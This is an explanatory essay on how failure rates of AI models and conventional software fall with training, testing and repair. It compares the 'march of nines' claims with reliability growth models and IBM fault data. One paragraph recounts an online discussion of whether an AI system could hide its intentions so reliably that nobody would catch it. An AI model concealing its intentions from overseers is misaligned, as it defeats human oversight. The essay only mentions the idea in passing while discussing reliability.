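# Can failure rates fall exponentially with more training, and do bugs get harder to fix as software becomes more reliable?

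## The claim, the objection, and what "exponential" means

Reliability is the degree to which a system does its job without failing. Engineers usually express it as a failure rate, such as failures per hour of flight, per mile driven, per task or per test. Good failure rates differ enormously between fields. A program that misreads one handwritten digit in a thousand is close to the best ever built, while driving in America causes about one death per 100 million miles, including deaths involving drunk and tired drivers.

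Unlike machinery, software does not wear out. Every copy has the same defects from the first day, and software becomes more reliable only when somebody changes it. Programmers find and repair defects in conventional software, mostly one at a time. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of numbers to examples. Its developers can also train it further with more data or computing, which may change all of its behaviour at once.

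People who have watched such models improve often expect their failure rates to drop by several powers of ten within a few years. Many software engineers instead expect each further gain in reliability to take more effort than the last, because testing finds the conspicuous bugs first and the remaining ones seldom appear. Both groups can be right about the same system, even though one describes exponentially falling failure rates and the other exponentially rising effort, because they may be measuring progress against different things.

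### Terms

A fault, or bug, is a defect in a program or model that makes it fail on some inputs. A failure is one occasion when the system does the wrong thing, in use or in a test. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or go years without causing any.

A payroll program that mishandles 29 February fails in one run out of 1,461 if the company runs it every day, and in one run out of 48 if the company runs it only on the last day of each month. The code is the same in both cases, but the failure rate per run is about thirty times higher in the second. The difference comes from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The rate at which a fault causes failures is called its fault size, and it depends on the profile as much as on the defect.

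Exposure is the amount of testing or use in which faults could have caused failures. A tester who starts in March, just after a leap day, can run the payroll program daily more than a thousand times without triggering the leap-day fault. A trained model often has no faulty line of code, only a class of inputs that it handles wrongly, but the same terms apply.

A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. Counting in nines is convenient because success rates of 99.9% and 99.99% look similar, even though a system with the first rate fails ten times as often.

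### Three statements of the dispute

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, asked why self-driving cars had lagged so far behind programs that handle language and images. She answered that researchers score models on their average performance, while a car has to match people in the worst case. She roughly estimated human reliability from one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. This gives one fatal decision in 10 billion, or ten nines of reliability (the post prints eleven). The best figure she had for a deep-learning model was 99.997%, from a text generator that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had built to be reliable. Vance was sure that AI would one day close this gap of about five powers of ten, but she added that each further nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort.

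She makes her other estimates the same way. There are some 40 million commercial flights a year and a handful of fatal crashes. If the pilot has 100 chances per flight to cause a fatal crash, that is about one fatal error per billion chances. Cosmetic surgery kills roughly one healthy patient in 300,000, so if each operation has 200 chances to go wrong, the surgeon's rate is one fatal error per 60 million chances. Vance had also worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs. By her account, the developers did not let the language model generate any text, and the system spoke only lines that people had approved beforehand.

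Commenters on the post questioned its denominators, with some justification. If a driver makes one choice per mile that could be fatal, instead of 100, human driving has eight nines of reliability rather than ten. Drivers also make many small mistakes and correct most of them a moment later, and a death is a very different kind of failure from a badly chosen sentence. Several commenters pointed out that drivers don't deserve all the credit for their reliability. Highway engineers and car designers spent a century making errors survivable, and surgery was far deadlier before surgeons improved their tools and procedures. The gap of five powers of ten therefore compares an unaided model with a person in a system that other people built to make mistakes less harmful, so it is a poor measure of how far the model itself has to go. These objections don't affect Vance's remark that each nine takes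 a unit of effort, which was a rule of thumb offered without data.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, made the same remark more firmly in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He called progress in self-driving a "march of nines" in which every nine takes "a constant amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He recalled a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014, which had made him think the problem was nearly solved. A car that fails on one ride in ten would still give most visitors a flawless ride. He thought the team got through two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla.

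If every nine takes the same amount of work, the failure rate falls exponentially with work, and a team of constant size will deliver nines at a constant pace. Karpathy meant this as a warning against optimism, and people quote it as one, but it is much more optimistic than the engineers' objection that each gain takes more work than the last. Two or three nines in five years means the failure rate shrinks by a factor of between 2.5 and 4 every year. That figure is loose, since Karpathy gave it from memory and did not say which failures he was counting.

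Patel doubted that AI in other fields would develop as slowly as self-driving did. He suggested that much of that decade went into basic perception and common sense, which newer models get from their general training. Deploying AI in a new field might then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because he still saw many gaps in what the models understand. They disagreed about how many nines a system has when it starts a new job, which doesn't settle how much work the next nine takes.

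The third statement comes from an exchange in the comments on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, a June 2023 post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The commenters were discussing whether an AI system could hide its intentions so reliably that nobody would ever catch it. One commenter argued that this was a long way off because AI systems did nothing very reliably, and expressed the argument mathematically.

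δ (delta) is the probability that a system fails on one attempt. A randomised algorithm, which makes some of its choices by chance, might return the right answer only two times in three. If we run it many times and take the most common answer, the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of runs. Reaching a failure probability δ then takes a number of runs proportional to log(1/δ), so going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles the number of runs. Error-correcting codes, which carry messages over noisy channels, behave the same way, and the commenter credited this scaling for the "five nines" that some branches of engineering achieve.

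Neural networks had not improved this way. When developers multiplied the computation by k, the error fell only by a factor of k^α, with α well below 1. The computation needed to reach an error of δ therefore grows as a power of 1/δ. With α = 0.5, the same step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 times as much computation. The commenter therefore expected AI systems to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive than what they did in 2023 before they did the 2023 tasks with 99.9% reliability.

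The other participant did not dispute the formula, but replied that people are also quite unreliable, and that where they achieve high reliability, they do it with procedures, second opinions and extra care when the stakes are high. The participant suggested that an AI system might learn to judge which of its own conclusions are shaky, try a question from several angles, and set up checks for errors. It could then be dependable in practice even with a mediocre error rate on any single attempt. The first commenter agreed that this was a likely route, but knew of no method for increasing reliability with the extra computation at the time of answering growing only as log(1/δ).

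The two were talking about different expenses. A developer pays for training once, and it improves every later answer, while a user pays for repeated runs and checks on every question. Calling repetition cheap also assumes that the runs fail independently, which is doubtful for a model that misunderstands a question in the same way each time.

### Four quantities on the horizontal axis

A graph can plot a failure rate against at least four quantities. Vance and Karpathy had in mind engineering work, the hours people spend finding and fixing failures. Exposure, measured in runs, hours or miles, is the natural choice for software testers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to fit a model. Forecasts are about calendar time, which, unlike the other three, passes regardless of any work, testing or training.

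The shape of the curve depends on this choice. In exponential decline, the failure rate falls by the same factor each time a fixed amount of input is added. In power-law decline, it falls by the same factor each time the input is multiplied by a fixed factor. Suppose a developer wants to bring a system from one failure in 100 tasks to one in 100,000, a gain of three nines in reliability.

If the failure rate falls exponentially, the developer needs three equal steps. If the first nine of reliability takes a team one year, the second and third will also take a year each, for a total of three years.

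Suppose instead that the failure rate falls as 1/t, where t is the total exposure so far, as happens when a program holds many faults of very unequal size. The developer then needs 1,000 times the exposure. If the system reached one failure in 100 after 10,000 test runs, the next nine takes 90,000 more runs, the one after that takes 900,000, and the third takes 9 million. These figures illustrate the engineers' objection, but they measure exposure and not, directly, hours of work, since a computer can make test runs overnight.

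Finally, suppose that error falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.5. Cutting error by a factor of 1,000 then takes 1,000 squared, or a million, times the compute. Exponents closer to zero require far more, and at −0.3 the same cut takes 10 billion times the compute.

| How the failure rate falls | Effect of one further nine on the total input | Input needed for 1 in 100 to become 1 in 100,000 |
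|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | adds a fixed amount | three equal steps |
| As 1/t | multiplies it by 10 | 1,000 times as much |
| As compute to the power −0.5 | multiplies it by 100 | 1 million times as much |
| As compute to the power −0.3 | multiplies it by about 2,150 | 10 billion times as much |

The second row is a power law with an exponent of −1. Over a single nine, an exponential and a power law may fit noisy measurements about equally well, and only a longer record can separate them. Someone who has seen a failure rate fall from 10% to 1% therefore still knows little about how much effort the next three nines will take.

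### From compute and exposure to calendar time

None of the last three rows gives a date. To get one, a forecaster has to know how fast the input grows. If the input grows exponentially over time, a power law in the input can become an exponential in time.

If the error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the training compute, and compute grows by a factor of g every year, then after t years compute has grown by a factor of g^t. The error has therefore changed by a factor of (g^t)^(−α), which equals (g^(−α))^t. Since the error changes by the same factor every year, it declines exponentially in calendar time. If compute grows fivefold a year and α is 0.3, the error falls by a factor of 5^0.3, or about 1.6, each year. At that rate, one nine (a tenfold cut in error) takes nearly five years, and the cut from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 takes a little over fourteen. If α is 0.5, the latter cut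 takes between eight and nine years.

In this example, error therefore falls exponentially over time, even though the computing for each nine costs over 2,000 times as much as for the one before. The decline is exponential in the strict sense, but it is far slower than the drop of several powers of ten in a few years that optimists hope for.

The same conversion applies to exposure. A fleet of constant size adds the same number of miles each year, so if its failure rate falls as 1/t and is one in 100 after the first year, it reaches one in 100,000 after a thousand years. If total mileage instead grows fivefold a year, reaching that rate takes a little over four years. Software can gather exposure especially quickly. Patel put the human driver's record at one mistake in 400,000 miles, or about seven years of driving, and said a coding agent with an equally good record would make its mistake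 in much less calendar time because it writes code without pause. A wide release also gathers exposure quickly, so faults are found sooner, but users suffer the failures.

All of these time estimates depend on how fast the input grows. If the yearly growth in compute dropped from fivefold to twofold, a nine at α = 0.3 would take eleven years instead of five, and if compute stopped growing, this source of improvement would stop too. If each nine takes a constant amount of work, progress doesn't require a growing input, because a team that stays the same size keeps adding nines at the same pace. If the amount of engineering work also grew exponentially, whether through hiring or because AI systems took over part of it, the failure rate would fall faster than exponentially in calendar time, provided that the work per nine stayed constant, as Karpathy claims.

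## Models of how reliability grows as bugs are found and fixed

Since the early 1970s, statisticians and engineers have built reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from its failures so far. In nearly all of these models, testers run the program until it fails, programmers look for the fault and repair it, and the testers run the program again. This produces a list of times between failures, which get longer if the repairs work. A growth model is a formula for how quickly they should lengthen.

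These models usually measure time as the hours a program spends running. Until 1975 researchers used calendar time, which didn't account for changes in how heavily people used the program. John Musa then proposed using processor time instead. According to *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), this made the models simpler and their predictions better. The failure rate in what follows is therefore a function of running time.

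A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. The statistician Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argued that failures can still be treated as random because nobody knows when use or testing will next produce an input that triggers the fault.

### How long one fault stays hidden

Let λ (lambda) be the size of a single fault, in failures per hour. In a short interval of h hours, the fault causes a failure with probability about λh and stays hidden with probability about 1 − λh. If we cut t hours of testing into n equal intervals, the fault stays hidden through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt).

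A fault of size 0.001 per hour causes one failure per 1,000 hours on average. It has a 90% chance of surviving 100 hours of testing, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 hours. A fault a hundred times smaller still has a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 hours. The formula only works if the triggering inputs occur at random and at a steady average rate. It doesn't apply to the payroll program's leap-day fault, because leap days come on a fixed schedule.

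We calculate a program's expected failure rate after t hours by multiplying each fault's size by its probability of having survived, then adding up the results. The main models differ in their assumptions about fault sizes.

### Equal faults

Jelinski and Moranda published the simplest assumption in 1972. A program starts with N faults, all of the same size φ (phi), and programmers repair each one perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, writes the failure rate before the i-th failure as

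z_i = φ(N − (i − 1)).

The failure rate is proportional to the number of faults left. It stays constant between failures and drops by φ at each repair, so its graph looks like a staircase whose steps are equal in height but get longer on average.

A program with 100 faults that each cause 0.001 failures per hour initially fails 0.1 times per hour, or once every ten hours. After t hours of testing, each fault remains with probability e^(−0.001t), so the expected failure rate is 0.1 × e^(−0.001t). This rate falls tenfold about every 2,300 hours, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303. After 2,300 hours, about ten faults remain and the program fails about once every 100 hours. After 4,600 hours, about one fault remains and the program fails about once every 1,000 hours.

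In this case, software reliability does improve exponentially, and each nine takes fewer repairs than the last. Starting from 100 faults, the first nine takes 90 repairs and the second takes nine, leaving one fault.

The third nine has a different meaning from the first two. After 6,900 hours, the expected number of faults is 0.1. If a company tested many such programs, about nine in ten would have no faults by then, and most of the rest would still have one fault and fail once in 1,000 hours. So once the expected number of faults falls below one, the exponential curve describes how likely a program is to have no faults, and no individual program fails at the average rate.

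Goel and Okumoto arrived at nearly the same curve in 1979. They gave the expected number of failures up to time t as a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the expected number of faults that testing would eventually reveal and b is the size of each. The failure rate is the slope of this curve, ab·e^(−bt). With a = 100 and b = 0.001, it matches the example above. Their rate falls smoothly instead of in steps, and the true number of faults varies randomly around a. Later variants use an S-shaped curve, in which the rate at which testers find faults rises before it falls.

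### Unequal faults

Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, rejected the assumption that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. Large faults, meaning those that cause failures often, tend to show up first, so programmers repair them first, and early repairs reduce the failure rate more than later ones. In some IBM products, the largest faults caused failures about three thousand times as often as the smallest.

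In Littlewood's model, each fault's size is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, α and β. The average size is α/β, and a smaller α makes the sizes more unequal. After t hours of testing and i repairs, the failure rate is

(N − i) × α/(β + t).

The first factor is the number of faults left, and the second is their average size, which shrinks as t grows because a fault that has stayed hidden for a long time is probably small. The estimated failure rate therefore falls during a stretch without failures, even though nobody has changed the program. In the Jelinski–Moranda model with known N and φ, the estimate stays constant during such a stretch.

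Suppose the program again has 100 faults with an average size of 0.001 per hour, but that α is 0.5 and β is 500, which makes the sizes very unequal. The program starts at the same 0.1 failures per hour. Averaged over all the ways testing might go, the rate after t hours is 0.1 × (500/(500 + t))^1.5. The first nine takes about 1,800 hours, which is less than with equal faults, because a few large faults cause most of the early failures. The second takes about another 8,500 hours and the third another 39,000. At the end of the first nine, about 46 faults remain, compared with ten in the equal-fault program at the same failure rate. After 1,800 hours of testing, the program with unequal faults therefore has the lower failure rate of the two, but it improves far more slowly from then on.

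Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 does not involve a count of faults at all. They supposed that each repair cuts the failure rate by a fixed percentage, so that after μ (mu) failures and repairs the rate is λ₀·e^(−φμ), where λ₀ is the rate at the start. In this formula φ is the proportional cut per repair. Since failures arrive more slowly as the rate falls, the repairs do too, and solving for the rate as a function of time gives

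λ₀/(1 + λ₀φt).

For large t, this is close to 1/(φt), the 1/t decline in the engineers' objection. The expected total number of failures grows without limit, as the logarithm of t, so there is always another fault to find. If the program starts at 0.1 failures per hour and every repair cuts the rate by 2%, the first tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes 4,500 hours, the second 45,000 and the third 450,000.

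The table sets the three examples side by side. Goel and Okumoto's curve belongs in the first row.

| Model and example | Hours of testing for the first, second and third nine | Repairs for the first, second and third nine |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda, 100 equal faults | 2,300; 2,300; 2,300 | 90; 9; 1 |
| Littlewood, 100 unequal faults (α = 0.5) | 1,800; 8,500; 39,000 | 54; 25; 12 |
| Musa–Okumoto, each repair cuts the rate by 2% | 4,500; 45,000; 450,000 | 115; 115; 115 |

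The last row bears on Karpathy's claim that every nine takes a constant amount of work. Under the Musa–Okumoto model, each nine takes 115 repairs, so he is right if the work consists of repairs and each repair takes about as long as any other. But each nine also takes ten times as much testing as the one before. Which measure matters more depends on whether programmers' time or test hours are scarcer. A company that can simulate millions of hours cheaply would be limited mostly by repairs, while one that has to drive cars on public roads would be limited mostly by test hours.

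### Which curve real programs follow

Littlewood's 2000 paper includes estimates of the mean time to the next failure at ten points in the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the estimate was 289 seconds. After 80 failures and 20,567 seconds, it was 490 seconds, an improvement of 70%. By the 130th failure, at 74,364 seconds, it had reached 1,054 seconds, only about double the estimate at the 80th failure. If reliability had grown exponentially, improving by another 70% with each further 14,000 seconds, the estimate would have risen more than sevenfold since the 80th failure.

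Over the whole record, testing time grew nearly twelvefold but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, so the failure rate fell more slowly than 1/t. These estimates come from a growth model and cover only one program. But Littlewood reported that every data set analysed at his research centre had shown similar diminishing returns. This is strong evidence against the assumption that all faults in ordinary software contribute equally to the failure rate.

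Lyu prints an example data set, with 24 failures in 72 hours, that is too short to tell the curves apart. Four failures came in the first eight hours and only one in each of the last three eight-hour periods. Fitting Goel and Okumoto's curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed failures most probable, gives about 31 faults in total, with seven still to be found. On that curve, the next nine of reliability, a tenfold drop in the failure rate, should take about 110 more hours of testing. Musa and Okumoto's curve fits the data almost equally well, but on that curve the same drop takes about 900 hours. For the next 72 hours, the first curve predicts about five failures and the second about ten, so another three days of testing would only begin to show which is right.

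### How well the models have predicted

Researchers have known for decades that they cannot tell in advance which model will predict well. *Recalibrating software reliability models* (Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues, 1990) notes that no growth model is accurate in all circumstances and proposes correcting each one using its own past errors. Before each failure, the model gives a probability that the failure will come within one hour, two hours and so on. When the failure comes, the analyst records the probability the model had given to a wait that short or shorter. For a good model, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 0, failures keep coming sooner than predicted, and the analyst can shorten the next predicted wait.

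Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, thought these methods could usually give accurate reliability figures from a program's test record, and that it was usually possible to know when to trust them, but only for modest levels of reliability. His 2000 paper describes a system in use that had reached about one failure per 100 hours after several hundred failures, while the requirement for flight-control software in airliners is one per billion hours. Test inputs also have to resemble real use. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, was more ambitious and applied reliability predictions to NASA's Space Shuttle flight software. He combined them with a risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing.

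Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) ran a broader test in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*. They used 60 records of defects found in commercial and open-source projects, many of them from older collections such as Lyu's (1996). For each project, they fitted six classic curves, including Goel and Okumoto's, to the first half of the record. They then used the best-fitting one to predict the cumulative number of defects through the second half, with a median error of 15.5%. They also trained a neural network on artificial records, generated from four of the classic curves with a little noise added. Its median error was 11.9%, and it did better than the best classic curve in 38 of the 60 projects and worse in 21. A network of the same design trained on real records from other projects had a median error of 12.6%.

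The 15% error is measured against the total number of defects, including those found before the prediction was made, so the error in predicting the defects still to be found can be much larger. Suppose testers have found 80 defects by the halfway point and will end up with 100. A prediction of 115 overestimates the total by 15%, but it overestimates the defects still to be found by 75%, because it implies 35 more and only 20 appear. The failure rate depends on the defects still to be found, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how well the models predict that rate. Fitting a model to half a project's history also doesn't test whether it can extrapolate over several nines of reliability.

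Companies rarely publish their defect records, and the public ones are mostly small and old. Musa's 1979 collection, which researchers still use, covers 16 systems. *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on Derek Jones's software engineering blog, Shape of Code, argued that there is too little data to tell whether any model predicts consistently better than the others. Most of the records behind the models come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, and academics still publish slight variations on old formulas fitted to a few tiny data sets. In another Shape of Code post, *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), Jones added that testers usually try to find as many faults as possible rather than imitate customers. A model fitted to their results therefore predicts how soon testers will find another fault, which helps in deciding when to stop testing but may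 have little to do with how often customers will see a failure.

The United States National Research Council reviewed the models for the Department of Defense and judged them more harshly than Littlewood did. In *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter in a longer report, it concluded that they have "at best, limited use" for predicting the future reliability of software in development, mainly because some corrections introduce new defects, so reliability often goes down as well as up. A formula with time as its only input also ignores the operational profile. And many developers now work until the program passes every automated test, which leaves no failures to fit a curve to. The council preferred to predict quality from measurements of the code and its history, such as the number of recently changed lines.

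The two verdicts are compatible. Littlewood had in mind a program that changes only when bugs are fixed, testers who imitate real use, and an analyst who checks each prediction against the next failure. The council was thinking of weapons systems whose developers are still adding features and whose eventual conditions of use are uncertain. Either way, the models are a poor basis for predicting a failure rate a thousand times lower than any yet observed. They are more useful for working out which assumptions would have to hold for the rate to fall that far. For example, an exponential decline over many nines of reliability requires faults of nearly equal size.

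### Failure rates that do not fall to zero

In all the models so far, the failure rate approaches zero if testing continues long enough. Littlewood was not sure that this happens in practice. In the system that had reached one failure per 100 hours, he could not tell whether the failure rate was heading for zero or for a level at which the faults introduced by repairs would balance those removed.

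Bastani and Chen (1990), in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs*, gave another reason why some failures remain however much programmers repair the code. The AI programs of the time searched through possible plans or routes using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually lead to a good answer. Such a program can give a bad answer even when every line of its code does what the programmer intended. Bastani and Chen called the sources of these failures intrinsic faults and added them to the Musa–Okumoto model. In the resulting model, failures come from two independent processes. The rate of one declines as programmers repair the code, while the rate of the other stays fixed.

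Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, worked this out for route planning, with a combat aircraft that has to avoid radar as their running example. They counted exposure in missions rather than hours. After i missions of testing, the probability of failure on the next one is approximately

λ₀/(λ₀θi + 1) + λ₂ + λ₃,

where θ (theta) plays the part of φ in the Musa–Okumoto formula. The first term comes from ordinary bugs. The constant λ₂ comes from heuristics that lead to a bad plan, and λ₃ from plans that the computer does not finish in time. To estimate λ₂, testers count the failures of that kind without repairing anything. If bad plans turn up on missions 2, 8 and 25, the estimate is 3 in 25, or about one mission in eight.

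A small constant is hard to detect at first, but it limits how reliable the software can become. Suppose ordinary bugs initially cause failures on one mission in ten and each repair cuts that rate by 2%, as in the earlier example, while the two constants add up to one failure per 1,000 missions. The first nine then takes about 5,060 missions instead of 4,500, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation in most test records. No amount of further testing and repair achieves the second nine.

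Debugging can't change the constants, but engineers can move the error floor by changing the hardware, the method or the definition of failure. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a faster computer would reduce failures from missed deadlines but not those from bad heuristics, which a better search method could reduce. They also doubted that every bad plan should count as a failure. A route with a 10% chance of detection by radar may be acceptable once but not on repeated missions, so they gave each bad plan a score between 0 and 1 and counted the system as failed only when the total passed a limit.

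Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, revived the two-process idea for machine-learning systems. They argued that the usual assumption that reliability approaches 100% as testing continues may not hold for these systems, because some errors are part of the algorithm and because performance depends more on the surroundings than it does for ordinary software. For instance, a system in use may encounter objects that were absent from its training data. Bastani and Chen's model cannot represent the effect of changing surroundings, because its residual failure rate is fixed. If a system's surroundings drift away from its training data, it may fail more often each year even if nobody changes it.

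## Why ten times the reliability takes ten times the testing

How quickly a program's failure rate falls depends on how unequal its faults are in size, and IBM had the records to measure that. In a study published in 1984, Edward Adams of IBM began by asking whether customers should install IBM's fix for a known fault at once or wait until the fault caused them trouble. Installing a fix takes work, and the fix may contain a mistake of its own, so the answer depends on how many failures the fault would otherwise cause.

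### Adams's measurements at IBM

Adams studied several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products and traced each failure to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990) reprinted his results in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how often they caused failures. A fault in the top class caused a failure about once in 1.58 years of one customer's use, and a fault in the bottom class about once in 5,000 years. The table below combines neighbouring classes, so each row covers roughly a tenfold range of failure rates.

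| Years of use per failure | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 or 5 | 1.4% | 53.7% |
| 15.8 or 50 | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 158 or 500 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 1,580 or 5,000 | 61.6% | 2.9% |

Over half of the failures came from 1.4% of the faults, while the smallest 61.6% of faults caused 2.9% of the failures. The nine products did very different jobs but had almost the same mix of fault sizes. For instance, the bottom class held between 31% and 34% of the faults in each product.

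If 10,000 customers run a program, a fault that affects each customer once every 5,000 years causes an average of two failures a year. A fault in the most frequent class causes a failure somewhere about every hour and a half. IBM could learn of the rarest faults only because so many customers ran its software, and the failure rates are estimates from a statistical model of the failure reports.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes early came from a few large faults, which appeared soon after a product's release. Once a product had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical customer was better off waiting for a problem before installing fixes.

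### From single faults to k/t

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball tried to explain why the failure rate of a large program seemed to fall only as k/t, where k is a constant and t is the number of random tests. This was puzzling because the probability that any one fault survives t tests falls exponentially, as e^(−εt), where ε (epsilon) is the fault's size in failures per test. They worked on the problem in 1995 and 1996 with methods from thermodynamics, but the main steps don't need those methods.

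Let N(t) be the number of faults left after t tests, and E(t) the expected number of failures on the next test. If programmers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, faults disappear as fast as failures occur:

dN/dt = −E.

A program that started with N₀ faults has lost N₀ − N(t) of them after t tests, so its average failure rate so far is (N₀ − N(t))/t. Since repairs only ever lower the failure rate, the current rate can't be higher than this average:

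E(t) ≤ (N₀ − N(t))/t.

If testers have found 50 faults in 10,000 tests, for example, we should expect the program to fail at most once every 200 tests from now on. And because testers can't find more than N₀ faults, the failure rate stays below N₀/t.

This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't explain why the failure rate of a large program stays anywhere near it. For that we need the sizes of the faults. Let ρ(ε) (rho) be the density of faults at size ε, so that a narrow range of sizes of width dε contains ρ(ε)dε faults at the start. Each of them adds ε to the failure rate if it survives, so

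E(t) = ∫ ε ρ(ε) e^(−εt) dε.

Suppose that ρ(ε) = k/ε, so that small faults are more numerous than large ones in exact proportion to how small they are. The two ε's cancel, leaving the integral of k·e^(−εt), which is k/t. A sum of many exponential declines, each at its own speed, has become a power law. (Some theories of how a neural network's error falls with training rest on similar sums.)

With this density, every tenfold band of sizes contains the same number of faults, about 2.3k. After t tests, nearly all the faults much larger than 1/t are gone and nearly all those much smaller remain. Each tenfold increase in the number of tests moves this boundary down by one band.

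Brady and colleagues gave a reason to expect roughly k/ε in a program that has already been tested a lot. Early testing would have quickly removed any surplus of large faults, and a surplus of extremely small ones would almost never cause a failure. This is the weaker half of their argument. Their mathematics shows that the product E × t should change slowly in a large program, but the product could still settle near zero, which would put the failure rate far below the limit. They ruled this out from experience, because large programs are in fact very hard to debug.

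IBM's faults fit the pattern only roughly. If they followed k/ε exactly, every row of the table above would contain the same number of faults, but the second row has more than five times as many as the first, and the last has about twice as many as the third. Brady and colleagues noted that the counts come closer to k/ε among the smaller faults.

If IBM's programmers had repaired each of these faults the first time it caused a failure, the first tenfold cut in the failure rate would have taken about 140 years of use, added up over all customers, and repairs to 23 of every 100 faults. The second would have taken another 2,200 years of use and repairs to another 50 of every 100. On Adams's figures, the second cut therefore takes about 16 times as much use as the first and twice as many repairs, which is worse than under the k/t rule.

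### An example with 100 faults in each band

Suppose a program's faults follow k/ε, with 100 faults in each tenfold band of failure rate from 0.1 failures per hour down to one failure per 10 million hours. That makes six bands and 600 faults, and k is 100/ln 10, or about 43. The table shows how many faults remain in each band as testing continues.

| Fault size (failures per hour) | Left after 1,000 hours | Left after 10,000 hours | Left after 100,000 hours |
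|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 to 1/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 | 96 | 70 | 10 |
| 1/1,000,000 to 1/100,000 | 100 | 96 | 70 |
| 1/10,000,000 to 1/1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Program fails once in | 23 hours | 230 hours | 2,300 hours |

Each column contains about 100 fewer faults than the one before, so each nine takes about 100 repairs. But the first of these nines takes 9,000 more hours of testing and the second takes 90,000, because the faults repaired for the second appear a tenth as often. Testers find a new fault every 90 hours on average between 1,000 and 10,000 hours of testing, and every 900 hours between 10,000 and 100,000.

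If a repair costs $2,000 and an hour of automated testing costs $1, going from one failure in 23 hours to one in 230 costs $200,000 for repairs and $9,000 for testing. The next tenfold improvement costs $200,000 for repairs and $90,000 for testing, and the one after that costs $200,000 and $900,000. The first two improvements therefore take roughly the same effort and the third takes much more, so people who worked on the same program at different stages could give different but accurate reports of whether the work was getting harder. If testing cost one cent an hour instead, the jump in effort would come two tenfold improvements later.

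In *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics*, Challet and Le Du saw a similar change in a simulation where 100 users reported bugs to ten programmers, starting with a completely broken program. At first the programmers had far more reports than they could handle, and the number of bugs fell by about the same amount in every period. Most bugs disappeared in this phase. Once the backlog shrank to about one report per programmer, progress depended on how soon users came across the remaining bugs, and it slowed greatly. Hiring more programmers helped less and less after a certain point. Challet and Le Du did not check the simulation against real projects, so it shows how such a slowdown can happen but not how large it is in practice.

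Some experimental evidence suggests that each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about the same number of repairs. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers debugged the same code repeatedly, starting from its original state each time and feeding it new random inputs. This gave them good estimates of the size of each fault, which varied widely. When they plotted the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of faults corrected, they got nearly a straight line, which means that each repair cut the rate by about the same percentage, as Musa and Okumoto assumed. A follow-up study found the same result in six more programs. The IBM figures fit Musa and Okumoto's assumption less well.

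### The worst case

Bishop and Bloomfield's 1996 paper *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* shows how a developer planning for years of use can work out how bad the failure rate could be, without guessing the distribution of fault sizes. It assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that programmers correctly repair every fault the first time it causes a failure, and that a repair doesn't affect the other faults.

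A fault of size λ still exists after t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

λe^(−λt).

Very large faults contribute little because testing has almost certainly removed them already, and very small ones contribute little because they rarely cause failures. The derivative of λe^(−λt) with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. A fault of that size contributes the most, 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718.

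After 1,000 hours, then, the most troublesome size is one failure per 1,000 hours. Such a fault contributes about 0.00037 failures per hour on average. A fault ten times smaller contributes a quarter as much, and one ten times larger only about a thousandth as much. Since no fault can contribute more than 1/(e·t), a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

N/(e·t).

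For the program with 600 faults, the limit after 1,000 hours is 0.22 failures per hour, about five times its actual rate. A program reaches the limit at time t only if all its faults have size 1/t. When fault sizes are spread over several powers of ten, only the faults near 1/t add much to the failure rate at any one time. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that for most realistic programs the limit would be less than ten times the actual rate.

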